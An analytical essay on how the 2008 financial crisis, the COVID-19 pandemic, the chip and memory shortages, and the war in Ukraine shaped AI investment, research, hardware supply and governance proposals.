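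It is conjecture that the recession brought in more people, and ImageNet may not have needed them. The 600 million seconds of work in the original plan would have taken 49,000 workers about three and a half hours each, or half as many workers about seven hours each. Money was the tighter limit, and Li writes that the laboratory spent two years "on the knife-edge of our finances". A recession might have helped by making people accept lower pay, but there is no evidence for that either.

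### Hendler's warning

In early 2008, months before Lehman failed, James Hendler, a computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, asked whether AI was heading for another winter. His answer in *Avoiding Another AI Winter* (Hendler, 2008) was "Not if we take action now." The article's index terms include DARPA and the European Union's research programmes, which suggests that public funding was the main concern.

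The crisis gave new reasons to worry about an AI winter. IndiaAI, an Indian government website, describes how a recession could lead to one. When budgets shrink, universities protect each department's core subjects at the expense of interdisciplinary work, which AI often is, and investors move to safer projects. Britain was in an economic crisis at the time of Lighthill's report, and its universities had to choose which programmes to cut.

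In 2009 the American government increased research funding. AI also had less of a reputation to lose than in the 1980s, when the industry promised to replace human experts. In 1984, after business enthusiasm for AI had exploded, the leading researchers Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank warned of a coming winter, and the industry began to collapse three years later. By 2008 many researchers had given up on neural networks, and much of the AI in commercial use was inside products that people didn't generally call AI, such as search engines. *AI Comes Of Age* (Anthes, 2009), an upbeat trade report published in the middle of the crisis, opens with a modest example, a Stanford robot fetching a stapler.

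Both explanations are plausible. The stimulus protected university research, while low expectations are the better explanation for why companies did not abandon AI.

### Bank regulation as a model for AI

The crisis also influenced thinking about AI safety, though only much later, through the rules governments made to prevent another banking collapse. In 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, set up the Financial Stability Board to succeed the Financial Stability Forum. The board monitors dangers that could spread between countries' financial systems and coordinates common standards, but it cannot force countries to adopt them.

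Basel III, an international agreement on bank safety, requires banks to fund more of their lending with shareholders' money, which can absorb losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Regulators weight each loan by its risk, and for every $100 of weighted loans, a bank normally needs at least $7 of shareholders' money. The largest international banks need more. Regulators identify those banks with a scoring system, and any bank that scores above a set threshold automatically comes under closer supervision.

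In a stress test, regulators imagine a severe recession, estimate what each bank would lose and check whether it would have enough capital left. American regulators tested 19 large banks in the spring of 2009 and told 10 of them to raise about $75 billion in total.

Several proposals for AI borrow from this system. In 2023 the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, called for a Geotechnology Stability Board, modeled on the bodies that protect financial stability. Wilkinson and colleagues draw on the crisis to recommend that governments draft treaties before an AI disaster, set the conditions that would trigger emergency powers, and give their AI safety institutes a formal role in using those powers. They argue that the financial reforms succeeded partly because they built on existing regulators and laws. The European Union's AI Act uses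 a threshold much as bank regulators do, and presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This resemblance does not prove that the Act's drafters copied the banking rules.

There is good evidence that the crisis gave people ideas for governing AI, but it is much less certain that those ideas would work as well for AI. Regulators can measure a bank's losses and capital both in money, and so calculate how large a shock it could survive, but AI has no agreed equivalent. Bank supervisors can also inspect a bank's accounts, whereas most AI regulators, as Wilkinson and colleagues point out, lack the computers to test the leading models themselves and have to rely on what developers tell them.

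## The COVID-19 pandemic

COVID-19 broke out in Wuhan, China, in December 2019. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020, and within weeks much of the world had closed its offices, schools and borders. The world economy shrank by about 3% that year, yet AI grew. In *How Has COVID Affected the AI Economy?* (2021), published by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson said the pandemic was accelerating a long growth trend. He was right about drug discovery and probably about data centres, but several of the year's most striking figures resulted from decisions companies made before the virus appeared.

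The table compares growth in 2020 with growth the year before. The figures for investment and papers come from the AI Index's yearly survey, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021). The hyperscaler figures come from Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operator Capex Sets New Record* (2020) and the firm's report for the previous year.

| Measure | Growth in 2019 | Growth in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
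| All corporate investment in AI | 12% | 40% |
| Private investment in AI start-ups | 5.7% | 9.3% |
| Hyperscalers' capital spending | 1% | 16% (first nine months) |
| Hyperscalers' spending on data centres | 11% | 18% (first nine months) |
| AI papers in journals | 19.6% | 34.5% |

### Investment and hiring

Total investment in AI reached $67.9 billion in 2020, but only $3.6 billion of the $19 billion increase came from private investment in start-ups. Acquisitions more than doubled. The AI Index suggests that the pandemic hurt small businesses and so encouraged larger ones to buy them.

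The two deals it names as examples don't fit this explanation, because both were announced before the pandemic. Nvidia completed its $7 billion purchase of Mellanox, which made networking equipment for data centres, in April 2020. The deal was announced on 11 March 2019, exactly a year before the pandemic declaration, according to Latham & Watkins (2020), the law firm that advised Mellanox. Capgemini's *Acquisition of Altran* (2019) shows that the French consultancy announced its bid for Altran, an engineering firm, in June 2019. The shares it bought in 2020 cost €3.3 billion, or about $3.6 billion (Capgemini, 2020). If the Index counted both deals in full, investment would have grown by about 17% without them, much closer to the 12% of 2019. A strict comparison would also remove older deals from the 2019 total, which would raise the growth rate again.

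The Index has since revised its totals upwards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows investment more than doubling from $103 billion in 2019 to $222 billion in 2020, after growing by 30% in 2019. Two deals worth less than $11 billion are too small to explain that increase. Investment probably did speed up in 2020, though by how much depends heavily on what counts as investment in AI. It peaked at $361 billion in 2021 and fell by 30% in 2022, as central banks raised interest rates.

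The pandemic's effect is clearer in where the money went. Private investors put $13.8 billion into AI for drug discovery and cancer research, about 4.5 times as much as in 2019. This increase of roughly $10.7 billion was three times the increase in private investment as a whole, so investment in all other AI start-ups must have fallen by a fifth, from about $35.6 billion to $28.4 billion. Brynjolfsson told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that the pandemic was "part of what drove" the money into drug discovery.

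AI investment in education and games also rose. AI companies in education raised $4.1 billion, much of which went to one Chinese online teaching platform. In a McKinsey survey cited in the AI Index, 27% of respondents said their companies had increased investment in AI because of the pandemic, 23% reported a cut and half reported no effect. In healthcare and pharmaceuticals, 44% reported an increase and 11% a cut.

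Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* concludes that the pandemic did not significantly harm private investment in AI. This is true of total investment, but companies outside medicine may have found it harder to raise money. The number of newly funded AI companies fell from nearly 4,500 in 2017 to about 700. Most of that decline came before the pandemic, and Brynjolfsson attributes the drop to a maturing industry in which successful companies grow larger.

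Brynjolfsson also uses maturity to explain what Stanford HAI's *The 2021 AI Index* (2021) calls America's "first drop in AI hiring ever". The drop was in job advertisements, which fell 7.6%, from 325,724 to 300,999. The AI Index gives 8.2%, apparently because it divided by the later number. But LinkedIn's data on people who started new jobs show that AI hiring rose in 2020 in all 14 countries studied, including the United States.

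The pandemic hit all six countries in the advertising data, but AI's share of job advertisements fell only in the United States. This supports Brynjolfsson's view that something about the American market was responsible. The recession probably contributed too, because a maturing market would normally slow down before it shrank.

### Cloud computing and the building boom

When offices, schools and shops closed, much of what people had done in them moved online. Video calls, recorded lessons and home deliveries all need servers. Organisations rented computing from cloud companies because few could buy and install enough servers of their own in a month. Renting also suited customers who did not know how long the closures would last, because they could stop paying when demand fell.

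The recession brought the hyperscalers more business. CRN's *COVID-19 Spurs Record Data Center Spending By Amazon, Google, Microsoft* reports that the 20 largest earned over 80% of their revenue from cloud computing, digital services and online sales, all of which the pandemic increased. Their revenue rose by 15% in the first three quarters of 2020, to $1.1 trillion. A cloud company has to keep spare capacity for busy periods, so when its customers use more computing, it has to build more. The hyperscalers' capital spending rose by 16%, about as fast as revenue, and they could pay for it out of what they earned.

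Hyperscale operators spent a record $37 billion in the third quarter of 2020. The previous record, set in the last quarter of 2019, was well over $32 billion, according to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operator Spending on Data Centers up 11% in 2019* (2020). Records are common in a growing industry, and 2020 looks less unusual against the longer trend. Spending jumped by 43% in 2018 (Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operator Capex Jumps 43% in 2018 while Telco Spending Remains Flat*, 2019), and growth then paused in 2019. It averaged 20% a year over those two years, faster than in 2020. Some of the growth in 2020 may have been a recovery from the pause that would have happened without the pandemic.

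Most of these servers did ordinary computing rather than AI, but they made the companies that later bought most of the world's AI chips bigger. The same demand for servers and home computers helped cause the chip shortage that began that year.

Nvidia's sales are a more direct measure of AI computing. Its data-centre revenue first passed $1 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 April 2020, when it rose 80% from a year earlier to $1.14 billion (Nvidia, 2020). About half of that quarter came before the pandemic declaration. CRN's *Nvidia Data Center Sales Soar As Hyperscalers Adopt A100 GPU* puts the increase over the previous quarter at 18%, so revenue was already about $970 million in the quarter that ended in late January. It needed to grow only 4% more to pass $1 billion, and it had been growing by an average of 15% a quarter. Nvidia attributed the April quarter's results partly to hyperscalers'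 purchases of its new A100, a chip that must have been in development long before the outbreak. Six years later, Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue was $75.2 billion (Nvidia).

### GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-3 at the end of May 2020, 11 weeks after the pandemic declaration. The language model had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and could attempt a new task from a few examples in its instructions. It did more than any other result that year to persuade companies that larger models were worth their cost.

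GPT-3 would very probably have appeared at about the same time without the pandemic. OpenAI had released GPT-2, a model of the same kind with less than a hundredth as many parameters, in February 2019. That July, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and supply it with computing power. In January 2020, OpenAI published measurements showing that language models improved predictably as they grew, which was the main reason to build a much larger one. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it contained nothing about COVID-19.

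For GPT-3, the A100 and the Mellanox deal, the date of the decision is a better guide to causes than the date of the result. Dates are less helpful for data centres, since a company might have planned a building in 2019 and doubled its size in 2020. Measuring the pandemic's effect on data centres would require the companies' plans from before March 2020, which they do not publish.

### Laboratories, visas and conferences

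University researchers had no rising revenue to protect them. Future Jobs Canada's *Computer hardware requests for CPU and GPU resources* tracks applications to Compute Canada, which shared out computing time among Canadian academics through a yearly competition. Requests had grown remarkably between 2012 and 2019, but in autumn 2020 requests for GPUs fell significantly and growth in requests for CPUs slowed. These applications were for computing time between April 2021 and March 2022, so the fall suggests that researchers were planning less work for that period.

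Requests for computing are only an indirect measure of research, and some academics may have found computing elsewhere. If requests fell similarly in other countries, the pandemic widened the already growing gap between universities and companies. According to the AI Index, large technology firms had contributed to 29% of the papers at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, by 2019.

The number of robotics papers posted online before peer review rose by 35.8% in 2020, slightly more than in any other AI subject the Index covered. Laboratory closures should have harmed robotics most, because a researcher can train a neural network at home but cannot easily test a robot arm there. However, many of these papers must have described experiments from before the closures, and researchers shut out of their laboratories had more time to write. Fewer experiments in 2020 would have reduced the number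 of papers only later.

Travel restrictions threatened the supply of AI talent. In early 2020 the United States barred most foreign travellers who had recently been in China, then those who had been in much of Europe. Its consulates stopped issuing routine visas in March. In June President Trump suspended new H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners, and the suspension lasted until the following March. AI was unusually exposed because foreign students made up 64% of new AI PhDs in North America in 2019. But 82% of those foreign graduates found jobs in the United States, and the restrictions mainly affected people who had not yet arrived, since those already in the country could mostly stay. Nobody appears to have counted how many AI researchers gave up or went elsewhere.

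Travel bans also forced conferences online, and attendance at nine major AI conferences almost doubled. NeurIPS had 22,011 participants, up 69% from 13,000 in Vancouver the year before (NeurIPS, 2020), but attendance had already grown by 50% in 2019. Organisers said the online format let more researchers from around the world take part. This is to be expected, since participants did not have to pay for flights or obtain visas.

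These attendance counts are not strictly comparable with earlier ones. IROS, a robotics conference, reported 25,719 attendees after leaving its recordings open for up to three months. One conference counted registrations, another counted users of its website, and a third estimated its attendance because some people may have joined anonymously. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026) advises caution with such figures for the same reason. The figures also count someone who watched one talk at home the same as someone who spent a week meeting possible collaborators, so they are a poor measure of how well the conferences worked.

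### Research on the virus

Many AI researchers turned to work on COVID-19. Hospitals were short of tests and beds, and models that could recognise the disease in a scan or predict which patients would need intensive care might have saved lives. Researchers built hundreds of these models, but doctors could safely use almost none of them.

Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) tracked this work in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, a "living" review that they updated as new studies appeared. It covered models that combined several pieces of information about a patient, using machine learning or simpler statistics. At least two reviewers assessed each model for bias with a standard checklist that covers the choice of patients, the information used to make predictions, the definition of the outcome and the analysis.

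By 7 April 2020, reviewers had found 66 COVID-19 prediction models and rated every one at high or unclear risk of bias. Some of the faults were basic. One model predicted severe disease in children from two blood measurements. Its developers had data on 105 children, only 8 of them severely ill, and tested the model on the same children they had used to build it, so its perfect score did not show how it would perform on anyone else.

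The final version, from 2022, covers 731 models or tests of existing models found up to February 2021. By then ordinary testing was widely available and had made most diagnostic models unnecessary, so Wynants and colleagues focused on the 606 entries that predicted who would fall ill or how an illness would develop. Only 29 of these (5%) had a low risk of bias, and two-thirds used too few patients.

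The review also shows that models performed worse when researchers tested them on new patients. It uses the C index, which for a prediction of death is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who dies than to one who survives. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Among studies at low risk of bias, those developing new models reported scores between 0.77 and 0.93, while those testing existing models on outside data reported scores between 0.56 and 0.78. Five models or groups of models still performed adequately, including QCovid, which estimated the risk to members of the public, and a British score for hospital patients who might deteriorate. Both use conventional statistics rather than deep learning.

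Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, examined models that analyze chest X-rays or CT scans. They searched for work from January to early October 2020, found 2,212 studies, and kept 319 after reading the relevant ones in full. They excluded papers that described their methods too poorly, which left 61. None of the models in these papers was fit for clinical use, although some papers reported accuracies as high as 99%.

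Problems with the data explain much of this contrast. Several papers compared scans of adults with COVID-19 with scans of children without it, so a network could score well by learning to tell adults from children. Anyone could add images to some of the public collections, and researchers using them could not check whether the patients had the virus. One team unknowingly tested its model on a collection that included the images used to train it. Only 13 of the 61 papers had publicly available code.

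Both reviews assess whether a study gives good reason to trust its model. A model from a poor study might still work, but a hospital would have had no way to know which ones did. Few patients' records were available in March 2020, which helps to explain the small samples. The emergency does not explain why 132 of the 215 deep learning papers that Roberts and colleagues excluded failed to describe properly how the final model was chosen. The pandemic led researchers to write these papers, but many of their faults probably came from weak habits in medical AI.

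AI had at least one success in drug research. In February 2020 the British company BenevolentAI used its AI system to search medical literature and data, and proposed baricitinib, an existing arthritis drug, as a treatment. A large British trial later found that the drug reduced deaths among hospital patients by about 13%. Brynjolfsson's claim that AI analysis of proteins also helped produce a vaccine in record time is doubtful, because Moderna had settled on its vaccine's design by mid-January 2020, using years of laboratory work on related viruses.

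### Safety priorities

The pandemic barely changed which AI risks companies worried about. In the McKinsey survey, the share of respondents who considered each risk relevant mostly stayed flat between 2019 and 2020. Cybersecurity remained the only risk that a majority considered relevant, while concern about personal privacy fell.

Biological risk received more attention, but governments did not sustain it. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress provided little of the money. People who studied global catastrophes had worried about engineered viruses well before COVID-19. In *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in ten from AI and one in thirty from engineered pandemics. Like GPT-3, the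 book came out during the pandemic but was the product of earlier work.

AI companies now test whether new models could help someone make a biological weapon. COVID-19 plausibly made companies and officials more willing to take that danger seriously, since they had just seen how much harm a virus could do. The question would have come up anyway as models learned more about biology.

The pandemic also gave people who fear advanced AI an argument for preparing early. If infections double every three days, 100 cases become about 100,000 in a month, and a government that waits a week before acting faces five times as many. By the time the danger is obvious, the easiest time to act has passed. People who expect AI progress to compound similarly apply this reasoning to safety measures.

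In May 2020 Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, saw the pandemic as a reason to doubt some researchers' hope that, if AI advanced gradually, people would learn from early failures, notice warning signs and agree that there was a problem. She pointed out that governments could have learned from the earlier SARS outbreak and had weeks of warning from China, but many still responded badly to COVID-19.

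The comparison works better as a warning about slow institutions than as a forecast. Epidemiologists understand why infections multiply, and each new infection does harm in itself, whereas doubling some measure of AI ability does not necessarily double the harm. Governments also knew they could respond to a virus by isolating the sick and paying for vaccines, the first of which arrived within a year. Researchers still disagree about the equivalent measures for advanced AI, so even a government that wants to prepare early will find it harder to do so.

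## The chip shortage of 2020 to 2023

The pandemic increased demand for cloud servers and home computers while disrupting the factories that make chips. By early 2021, carmakers were stopping production because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars. AI companies suffered much less, because their chips came from newer production lines. The shortage later influenced AI through Nvidia's purchasing and government subsidies for chip factories.

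### How the shortage arose

Car sales collapsed in spring 2020, and carmakers cancelled their chip orders. Foundries gave the free capacity to makers of laptops, games consoles and network equipment, which were selling well during the lockdowns. When car sales recovered later that year, sooner than the industry had expected, carmakers had to wait behind these other customers. Foundries couldn't increase supply quickly, because a chip takes months to make and a new factory takes years to build.

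Chip supply was tight before the pandemic. The US Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) notes that manufacturers already had trouble getting equipment to make older kinds of chip, while electric cars and 5G phones were increasing demand. From the second quarter of 2020 through 2021, chip factories ran at over 90% of capacity, which left little spare capacity to make up for accidents.

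In February 2021 a freeze in Texas cut power to chip factories in Austin, and in March a fire stopped production at a Japanese plant owned by Renesas, a leading maker of car chips. COVID-19 outbreaks closed plants in Malaysia that package and test chips. TSMC trucked in water to keep its factories running through Taiwan's 2021 drought, the worst in more than fifty years, though accounts of the shortage often list the drought as a cause. In 2022 the war in Ukraine threatened supplies of neon, a gas used in printing chips.

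In September 2021 the Commerce Department asked companies about their chip supplies and received more than 150 responses. Buyers' median stock of the chips they found hardest to get had fallen from 40 days' worth in 2019 to less than 5. A factory with 40 days of chips can keep working through a three-week closure at an overseas supplier, but one with 5 days has to send its workers home. The finding rests on only 25 chip users (Knight, *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels*) and covers just 160 products that companies had singled out as scarce (Electronic Design, *U.S. Warns Chip Shortage to Last Into Late 2022 as Inventories Dip*), so stocks of other chips were probably higher.

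### How ordering magnifies demand

Buyers' median demand for these scarce chips was up to 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019, or about 8% a year. Such a modest rise can cause a severe shortage because of the bullwhip effect, in which orders tend to grow faster than sales at each step up the supply chain.

Suppose a carmaker buys chips through a parts maker, which buys them from a chip company, which orders them from a foundry. Each of the three buyers keeps one month's worth of chips in stock. The carmaker's use of chips rises from 100 a month to 110 and stays there.

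| Buyer | Usual monthly order | Order in month 1 | Order in month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmaker | 100 | 120 | 110 |
| Parts maker | 100 | 140 | 100 |
| Chip company | 100 | 180 | 60 |

In month 1 the carmaker orders 110 chips to use and 10 to enlarge its stock. The parts maker assumes that orders of 120 will continue, so it buys 120 to pass on and 20 for its own stock. The chip company likewise assumes that orders of 140 will continue, and it orders 180 from the foundry. In month 2 the carmaker needs only 110, which leaves the parts maker with 10 chips too many and the chip company with 40 too many. A 10% rise in chip use therefore raises orders to the foundry by 80% in month 1, and those orders then fall by two-thirds, to 60, in month 2.

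Buyers can over-order during a shortage even when nobody panics. If a foundry starts delivering only 80% of each order, a buyer who needs 110 chips has a reason to order 138, and other buyers will inflate their orders too. They cancel the excess once deliveries improve.

It is hard to tell how much buyers hoarded chips or inflated their orders, because companies keep their orders confidential. The Commerce Department found no evidence of hoarding, according to Asia Business Daily's *Inventory Drops to 5 Days*. Buyers with less than five days of stock had not hoarded those chips, but they may have placed inflated orders that nobody could fill. The surpluses of 2022 are better evidence of over-ordering, although falling consumer demand also contributed to them.

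### Why a cheap part can stop a factory

The US Department of Commerce reported that carmakers built nearly 8 million fewer cars in 2021 than expected, and that some analysts put the lost revenue at more than $210 billion. The missing part was often a microcontroller, a small chip that runs a single function such as the windows. It costs very little, but a carmaker cannot use a different one without redesigning and retesting the system around it.

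In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) measured how such disruptions spread, using 30 years of major American natural disasters. Listed companies in the United States must report any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales, so they could identify such customers of suppliers in disaster areas. They compared these customers' sales growth with that of other companies in the same quarter, allowing for each company's usual growth and for disasters that struck the customer directly.

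When a disaster hit a supplier, its customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, and they did not make up the lost sales later. For every dollar of sales that suppliers lost, customers lost $2.40. The losses were significant only when the supplier was hard to replace, which Barrot and Sauvagnat judged by its research spending, its patents and whether it sold a standardised product. The customers' other suppliers lost sales too, presumably because a company that can't finish its product buys fewer of the other parts. The losses did not spread between companies that were not trading with each other at the time, so a general fall in demand is an unlikely explanation.

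These disasters were short and local, and customers could sometimes buy elsewhere. In a worldwide shortage, customers have fewer alternatives, so the losses could be larger. Akimitsu cites similar evidence from Carvalho and colleagues, who traced the effects of Japan's 2011 earthquake to the suppliers and customers of the companies it damaged. Akimitsu also cites Bai and colleagues, who attribute much of the inflation of 2021 to shipping disruptions.

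### How far AI was affected

AI developers depend on suppliers that are even harder to replace than a carmaker's, but those suppliers kept operating in 2021. Chipmaking methods are named in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer methods. The Commerce Department found the worst shortages in microcontrollers made by 40 to 250 nm methods, and in chips for managing power and sensing light, some of which were made by even older methods. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, the main AI chip of the time, using a 7 nm method.

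Gaming graphics cards were scarce, and resellers often charged more than twice the list price in 2021. Demand from gamers and cryptocurrency miners explains this better than the car industry's troubles do. The high prices affected students and small laboratories that trained models on gaming cards, as AlexNet's inventors had, but large AI companies mostly used data-centre chips.

Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than tripled between the quarter that ended in April 2020 and the one that ended in July 2022, when it reached $3.81 billion. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results* says supply chain disruptions kept this figure "somewhat short" of expectations. The company moved some orders into the next quarter but delivered $287 million of others early. Without those early deliveries, data-centre revenue would have fallen by 6% from the previous quarter instead of rising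 by 1%. The shortage evidently delayed some AI hardware by a few months, but there is no sign that it held up any important model.

Waiting times also show that the general shortage and the later shortage of AI chips were separate. Across the chip industry, the average wait between order and delivery peaked at about six months in 2022 and then fell. But in 2023, waits for Nvidia's new H100 were getting longer, because ChatGPT had set off a rush for AI chips and TSMC could not package enough of them. That September, TSMC said it was meeting about 80% of its customers' packaging needs.

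### Nvidia's surplus and the ChatGPT boom

As waiting times grew, Nvidia had to commit to buying supplies further in advance. Its purchase and supply commitments doubled from $4.79 billion in August 2021 to $9.59 billion in May 2022. Its gaming revenue then fell by 44% in one quarter.

In August 2022 Nvidia wrote down $1.22 billion, recording a loss on goods it no longer expected to need. About $570 million was for goods already in stock. The other $650 million was for excess purchases it had promised to make, and for penalties for cancelling orders or leaving reserved capacity unused. Colette Kress, the finance chief, said in the company's preliminary results (Nvidia, 2022) that it had made the commitments during "severe component shortages". GfxSpeak's *Nvidia Q2 FY23 results* argues that Nvidia had also misread demand from cryptocurrency miners for the second time. The two explanations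 are compatible, since a bad forecast costs more when a company has committed to purchases a year ahead. Write-downs for the whole financial year came to $2.17 billion, according to Game Industry Library.

OpenAI released ChatGPT three months after Nvidia's August write-down. The write-down covered data-centre products as well as gaming ones, so Nvidia may have had spare AI chips when the boom began. At the end of April 2023 it held $4.61 billion of inventory, enough for 165 days at the rate it was then selling, up from 93 days the previous July. Nvidia's *Q1FY24 CFO Commentary* also lists $7.27 billion of supply commitments and $3.40 billion of prepaid supply agreements. Data-centre revenue rose by 141% to $10.32 billion in the next quarter (Nvidia, 2023). Customers were buying the older A100 as well as the H100 (interactive investor, *ii view*, 2023), so leftover A100s would have sold.

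However, inventory fell by only about $0.3 billion that quarter, so most of the chips Nvidia sold must have been newly made. Since a foundry makes an AI chip's logic about 16 weeks before the chip ships, much of the production must have begun before the quarter did. The capacity Nvidia had reserved and partly paid for in advance was therefore probably more useful than its unsold chips. The surplus plausibly let the boom accelerate a few months sooner, and it could have helped more if Nvidia had not paid to get out of orders during part of 2022.

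### Subsidies and the Arizona factories

The shortage helped persuade Congress to pass the CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022. The act provided about $52 billion for the chip industry, including $39 billion for factories. It also created a separate tax credit worth 25% of a company's investment in chip factories. The Commerce Department had used its survey to argue for the money.

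Much of this might have happened without the shortage. Members of Congress introduced the first version of the bill in June 2020, largely out of concern about China. TSMC had announced its first Arizona factory a month earlier. Private investment was also rising before Congress approved the funding. An industry forecast put chipmakers' capital spending at nearly $150 billion in 2021, compared with a previous record of $115 billion.

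TSMC's direct grant was $6.6 billion, about a tenth of the $65 billion it then planned to spend in Arizona. It raised the plan to $165 billion in March 2025, as President Trump threatened tariffs on imported chips, and to $265 billion in July 2026, according to James (2026) in *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*. *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (EconoTimes, 2026), published on 5 December, still gave the total as $265 billion and did not include the further $100 billion that Deutscher had reported.

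The table combines the July progress report in Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) with production dates from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

| Arizona factory | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| First (4 nm) | Increasing production and contributing to profits |
| Second (3 nm) | Equipment due from October 2026, volume production in the second half of 2027 |
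| Third | Equipment due in September 2027 |
| Fourth | Site preparation under way by July |
| Fifth | Construction begun on 4 December, no public production date |

Saleem (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* that TSMC's first Arizona factory produced some of Nvidia's first American-made GB300s in July 2026. Six years after TSMC's announcement, Arizona could make the logic for a leading AI chip but still relied on Taiwan to package it.

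The American subsidies favoured advanced chips, although the shortage had mainly affected older ones. The CHIPS Act reserved only $2 billion of its manufacturing subsidies for older chips, but Texas Instruments and GlobalFoundries, which mostly make them, later won about $3 billion in total. AI companies therefore gained more from the response to the shortage than they had lost during it.

Japan addressed the original shortage more directly. It offered up to ¥476 billion (about $3.5 billion at the time) for a TSMC factory in Kumamoto that makes chips by older methods for customers including the car industry. Production began there in late 2024. The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 aimed to raise €43 billion of public and private money by 2030. In 2025, Intel cancelled the largest project planned under the act, a factory in Germany that had been promised nearly €10 billion in aid.

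### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

By late 2025 demand from AI was causing a memory shortage for other buyers. Computers and phones need DRAM, the working memory that holds data while a program runs. High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips use, is made of stacked DRAM but takes roughly three times as much factory capacity per bit, so manufacturers give up about three bits of ordinary memory for each bit of it they make. *AI keeps consumer prices high in ‘RAMaggedon’ chip crunch* (2026) attributes the shortage to this switch. Memory makers had also cut investment in 2023, after heavy losses from the post-pandemic surplus, so they entered the AI boom with less capacity than they might have had.

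AI's demand then spread to ordinary memory, because AI agents do much of their work on general-purpose servers, which use the same DRAM as personal computers. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites estimates by Counterpoint, a research firm, that DRAM revenue rose by 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to nearly $200 billion, while the amount of memory shipped grew by only about 4%. The average price must therefore have risen to about 4.5 times its level a year earlier. High-bandwidth memory's share of that revenue fell because revenue from ordinary memory grew even faster.

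Phone and PC shipments fell by about 20%. *AI memory crunch hits smartphones and PCs, splitting winners from losers* (Li, 2026) reports that makers of cheap devices suffered most. *New report warns AI data center boom squeezes memory-chip supply* (McGreevy, 2026) describes a policy report's warning that cars could become more expensive too. Samsung made a record profit, mostly from memory, while its phone and network division lost money. Samsung's finance chief expects the shortage to worsen in 2027 and last through 2028.

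AI companies may now be repeating the over-ordering of 2021. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts Nvidia's commitments at $390 billion, about 3.4 times its latest quarterly revenue. In May 2022, just before the surplus, the ratio was about 1.2. The new total may include more than chip supplies, and demand for AI chips has so far kept up with Nvidia's orders. But in 2022 growing data-centre sales partly offset the fall in gaming sales. By Nvidia's figures, data centres now bring in 93% of revenue, so it has no other business large enough to cushion a fall in demand for AI.

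## Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022, when chips were already scarce. The war threatened the supply of neon to chip factories worldwide, but the factories kept running. The war had a far larger effect on AI in Russia, which lost its main source of chips and many of its programmers, and on military AI in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It also raised energy and food prices, adding to the inflation that led central banks to raise interest rates that year.

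### Neon and the chip factories

Chip factories print circuits by shining ultraviolet light through a patterned plate onto a silicon wafer. For most printing steps, the light comes from a laser that runs on a gas mixture that is about 96% neon. The neon carries the small amounts of argon, krypton or other gases that produce the light, and factories have to replace it regularly. The machines that print the finest circuits use a different light source, but even the most advanced AI chips have many layers that need the older lasers.

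Air is only 0.0018% neon, so only a very large air-separation plant can collect enough to sell, and most plants of that size supply oxygen to steelworks. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russian steelworks kept collecting crude neon and Ukrainian companies kept purifying it. Alper (2022), in *Exclusive-Russia's attack on Ukraine halts half of world's neon output for chips*, reported that two of these companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, made 45% to 54% of the world's chip-grade neon. Both stopped work soon after the invasion. Chipmakers could not quickly replace them, because testing and approving a new source of neon takes 3 to 18 months, according to DeCarlo and Goodman (2022), in *Ukraine, Neon, and Semiconductors*.

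Prices rose steeply, though not only because of the war. In China, neon rose from 400 yuan per cubic metre in October 2021 to more than 1,600 in late February 2022, partly because China had closed steel mills to reduce pollution before the Winter Olympics. In March it reached 16,000 yuan, according to Pan's *War in Ukraine inflates price of neon for chip-making*. The increase attributable to the war was therefore closer to tenfold than to the full fortyfold rise since October. South Korean chipmakers at one point paid 30 million won (about $23,000) for 47 litres, 20 times the earlier price, according to TheElec, a Korean trade publication.

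No major chipmaker reported stopping production for lack of neon. High prices alone were unlikely to stop one, because neon, like gallium, accounts for very little of the cost of a chip. DeCarlo and Goodman put the American market for these laser gases at about $40 million. A tenfold price rise would have cost American buyers an extra $360 million or so a year, which is little for an industry with annual sales in the hundreds of billions.

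The main danger was running out of neon, but large chipmakers had stocks for two months or more, and Taiwan's government said its companies had prepared "safety stocks". ETCentric's *Pandemic Prepared Chipmakers for New Scarcity Due to War* credits some of this resilience to changes the industry made after the shortages of 2020 and 2021. A two-month supply would have lasted only until late April, so chipmakers also needed new suppliers and ways to use less neon.

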